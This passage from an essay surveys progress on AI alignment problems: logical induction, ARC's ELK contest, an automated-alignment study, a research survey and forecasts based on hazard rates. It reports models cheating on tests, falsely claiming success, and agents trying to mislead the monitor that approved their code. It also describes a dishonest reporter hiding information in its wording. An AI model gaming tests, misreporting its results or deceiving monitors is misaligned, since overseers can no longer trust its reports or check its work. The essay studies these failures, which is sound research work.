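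The criterion also works for statements about the prices themselves. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. Otherwise it is false and everyone should sell. No price is therefore stable. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

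They also give an algorithm that meets the criterion, yet they call the result only a "partial solution". They write that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", so researchers instead list properties that a good reasoner should have. They discuss four that logical induction doesn't deliver:

- It can't concentrate on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.
- It offers no guarantee of sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.
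- It finds new theories only by brute force, so it doesn't explain how a scientist invents one that accounts for old evidence, as Einstein did for Mercury's orbit.
- It is far too slow to use.

The second gap affects another entry on the same agenda, because Soares and Fallenstein listed logical counterfactuals as a separate problem.

The original problem is more fairly called partly resolved than resolved, though this depends on how one reads it. The agenda called for a method of approximating consistent probabilities, and this one, which appeared 21 months later, does so. But the probabilities become fully consistent only in the limit, and no program can calculate in general how long a good approximation will take. The method therefore gives little assurance to a reasoner with limited time, which is the case the agenda was about.

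Any logician can check the theorems, but deciding whether the criterion captures good reasoning takes judgement. Nate Soares co-wrote both the agenda and the solution, though in this case he and his co-authors claimed less than the agenda's wording allowed.

### A prize for eliciting latent knowledge

The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training an AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer.

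ARC's standard example is a diamond in a room with a camera. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture doesn't change. The predictor's internal state may still represent that the diamond is gone. A reporter that translates this state would answer that the diamond is gone, while one that simulates a human viewer would answer that it is still there. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on human answers doesn't distinguish between them.

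*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if it did not solve the problem. ARC could publish further counterexamples during the contest, which later entries would also have to handle. It warned that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion.

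The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, and no prize exceeded $20,000. ARC then described a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, so the contest did not produce a solution.

One family of proposals required the reporter's answers to change gradually when the world changes gradually. Suppose a thief makes a series of attempts to steal the diamond, raising a screen in front of the camera faster each time. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A reporter that simulates a viewer would suddenly switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there", although the tenth attempt hardly differs from the ninth. Penalising sudden switches should therefore favour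 the honest reporter. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes the stored text but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest reporter would also have to switch suddenly.

Another family of proposals rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI reconstruct what the predictor knew. But a dishonest reporter could also help the second AI, by hiding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check.

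The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. A larger problem is that the goal is a strategy for which ARC can't think of a counterexample, so the verdict depends on the judges' imagination, and a strategy that passes could fail later. The standard may also be stricter than necessary, because ARC considers the worst case, which it says "may or may not come up in practice", and it was unsure whether one of its own counterexamples was computationally feasible.

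Work on ELK has since led to other open problems. The Alignment Research Center published a paper on how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, and described this as an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

### Measuring how models behave

Some alignment failures are easier to judge because researchers have benchmarks for them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten such failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking. Two of the authors work with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

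Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score for how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed. A method that raised good behaviour from 60% of cases to 80% closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero, whatever it achieved on the others. The evaluators also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

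For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair contest, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it.

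"Mitigated" here means reduced rather than eliminated. In two comparison runs on sycophancy with all the agents' tools in place, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The benchmarks are only proxies for what a model does in use, and relying on one alone produced methods that didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after long reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks, which is a normal part of building current models. Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Agents can't reduce a failure that has no benchmark, perhaps because it is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

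These are reasons to treat the result as ten measured improvements instead of ten solved problems. Measuring improvements still has an advantage over the ELK contest as a way of judging progress, since other people can repeat the measurements.

### Counting research

The broadest attempt to track the field is a yearly survey. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, comes from Arb Research and covers December 2024 to November 2025. Its compilers reduced more than 2,000 links to about 700 and sorted them by research agenda, spending about two hours on each entry.

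The survey records outputs, not solutions. It lists 57 outputs on attacking current models to see how they fail, 44 on sparse coding (breaking a network's activity down into interpretable features) and six on debate between AI systems. A related page, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*, matches 24 research agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to the tendency of agents to resist correction, among other core problems. The compilers guessed which problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded, so the figure of 24 measures interest in the problem, which could be high because the problem is nearly solved or because nobody knows how to solve it.

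The survey also has a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but an agenda can end because its founders lost interest. The compilers say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that fits in a paper. A commenter who works on one agenda also reported that the titles of its three listed outputs didn't match any real papers or posts. The survey is useful for learning who works on what, but not for calculating a completion rate.

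### The 2016 list after ten years

None of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has a set standard for when it counts as solved, so an auditor can only assess what has improved and what still goes wrong.

**Reward hacking** is the best-measured problem. Chen and colleagues reduced it in a small model, and the improvement carried over to a larger one. But recent models still do it when a task is hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These tasks are meant to provoke cheating, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

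The agents that Chen and colleagues used to make other models safer also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. As of 2026, researchers can therefore measure and reduce reward hacking but not prevent it.

Scalable oversight has produced several proposals, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to a single step that a person judges. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see two gaps in the existing proposals. Some of the small steps still need judgement on which experts disagree, and nobody has a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other. The field is also small. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that between two and 20 full-time researchers work on using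 weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

**Distributional shift** looks more manageable. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that worked on unseen benchmarks and made one model less likely to answer confidently when it didn't know. Bowkis and colleagues consider the shift from training to deployment less worrying than other obstacles, because developers can keep training a system on data from its use. The shift from today's models to much more capable ones is harder, and nobody can yet test a method on those models.

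**Side effects** are no longer a separate agenda in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. Instead, the review defines the whole field as work to prevent AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". The nearest of the ten measured failures is power seeking, where a model takes harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need. That covers only part of the problem, since a robot can knock over a vase without seeking power.

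**Safe exploration** has no agenda of its own either. The closest agenda is "guaranteed-safe AI", which would put a gatekeeper between a system and the world to allow only provably safe actions. The survey lists five outputs for that agenda. Chen and colleagues used a weaker safeguard, a monitor that had to approve each agent's code before it ran. In eight of the 39 cases of cheating, the agent tried to mislead the monitor.

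The table shows whose agreement a claim of success would need. The assignments were made for this reference.

| Problem | Who would have to agree | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Outside testers who choose their own tasks | No agreed rate of cheating is low enough |
| Scalable oversight | Experts who know the right answers | The problem is about tasks that experts can't judge |
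| Distributional shift | Operators in each new setting | Nobody can test every future setting |
| Side effects | The people whom the system affects | They may disagree about what counts as harm |
| Safe exploration | Engineers and safety regulators | Nobody has set an acceptable accident rate |

None of the five problems counts as resolved, so the completion rate after ten years is zero. This is weak evidence about the hazard rate, the chance that an unsolved problem is solved in a given year. If that rate were 1% for each problem, the chance that all five would remain unsolved after ten years would be 61%. Even at 6%, it would be 5%.

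### Using mathematics as a starting estimate

Bergal's suggestion that the waiting times of conjectures could give a starting estimate for theoretical AI problems has some merit. People who write lists tend to pick problems they think they can make progress on, and a record of how long other hard problems took is a check on their optimism. Some alignment problems are also close to mathematics. In utility indifference, for example, the problem is to determine whether a function with certain properties exists. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.59% a year, such a problem has about a 6% chance of being solved within ten years.

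But that rate comes from conjectures that people remember as notable, many because they went unsolved for decades. Alignment problems are newer, and few people have worked on some of them, so the easiest progress may still be ahead. Logical uncertainty, for example, had a partial answer within two years.

A more serious objection is the lack of criteria for when a problem counts as solved. On Hilbert's list, the nine problems with a clear criterion were solved at a rate of about 0.9% a year. The other 14 had one resolution in 1,736 problem-years, or 0.06% a year. Most items on the two alignment lists classified earlier resemble the second group. The choice of rate changes the estimate about 16-fold, and the lower rate is low partly because people can rarely agree that a vague problem is finished, even when knowledge about it has grown.

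### Solutions that expire, and deadlines

Survival analysis treats a solved conjecture as permanently solved because a correct proof stays correct, but an alignment method may stop working on the next model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test their methods only on systems weaker than people, and the misbehaviour of those systems is often easy to spot.

A hazard rate from mathematics measures only how quickly open problems are solved, so a model of alignment would also need a rate at which solutions fail. Suppose researchers solve 10% of the open problems each year, while new systems break 20% of the existing solutions. The share solved would level off at one third, because 10% of the remaining two thirds equals 20% of one third.

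Errors also do more harm in alignment than in mathematics. Mathematicians accepted a wrong answer to Hilbert's problem 21 for about 80 years without much harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that scientists in most fields correct their mistakes by trying again, as physicists did when they abandoned the aether, the medium that light waves supposedly travelled through. In alignment, a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

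A safety method is useful only if it arrives before the system that needs it, whereas a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be as good in 20 years as it would be today. The relevant figure for alignment is therefore the chance of solving a problem before that system is built, and nobody knows when that will be.

The calculation also depends on how many of the problems need solving. Suppose a list has five independent problems, each with a 1% chance of being solved per year, and ten years are available. If safety requires all five solutions, the chance of success is about 1 in 130,000. If any one of them is enough, it is 39%. The real chance is probably somewhere between these, because different approaches depend on different problems. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require a solution to ELK, but it does require solving the related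 problem of matching an AI's concepts to ours. AI could therefore turn out either safe or disastrous if few of the problems on a list are solved.

### Whether faster mathematics means faster alignment research

AI systems solved some of Bloom's hard Erdős conjectures about a hundred times faster than the old rate predicted. If they could do the same for alignment problems, forecasts based on rates from before 2025 would be far too low.

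Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that mathematical rates might carry over to alignment. Their agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. The agents did no better in 30 further runs that started from a human idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an audit of all ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

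Bowkis and colleagues explain why this success may not spread. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem and raising a benchmark score are crisp tasks, while deciding what the score implies about a future system is fuzzy. Human judgement is also systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, so training an AI to satisfy human reviewers teaches it to make the mistakes they miss.

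Large amounts of AI research could also create false confidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Agents that share training data are likely to share assumptions. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach.

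The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that have benchmarks because these are easier to supervise, and they say their results may not extend to open-ended research. The disagreement is over how much of alignment can be turned into measurable tasks.

Progress on alignment also has to be compared with the speed of AI development. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If AI tripled researchers' yearly chance of solving an alignment problem from 1% to 3%, but also cut the time available from 20 years to five, the chance of solving it in time would fall from 18% to 14%.

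Better tests of fuzzy research could show which effect is larger. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents records of finished projects too recent to be in their training data and checking whether they reach the known results. They also suggest tasks that a specialist can judge but a layperson can't, to see whether an oversight method helps laypeople reach the specialist's verdict. In both cases the examiner knows the answer, so researchers could count failures as well as successes.
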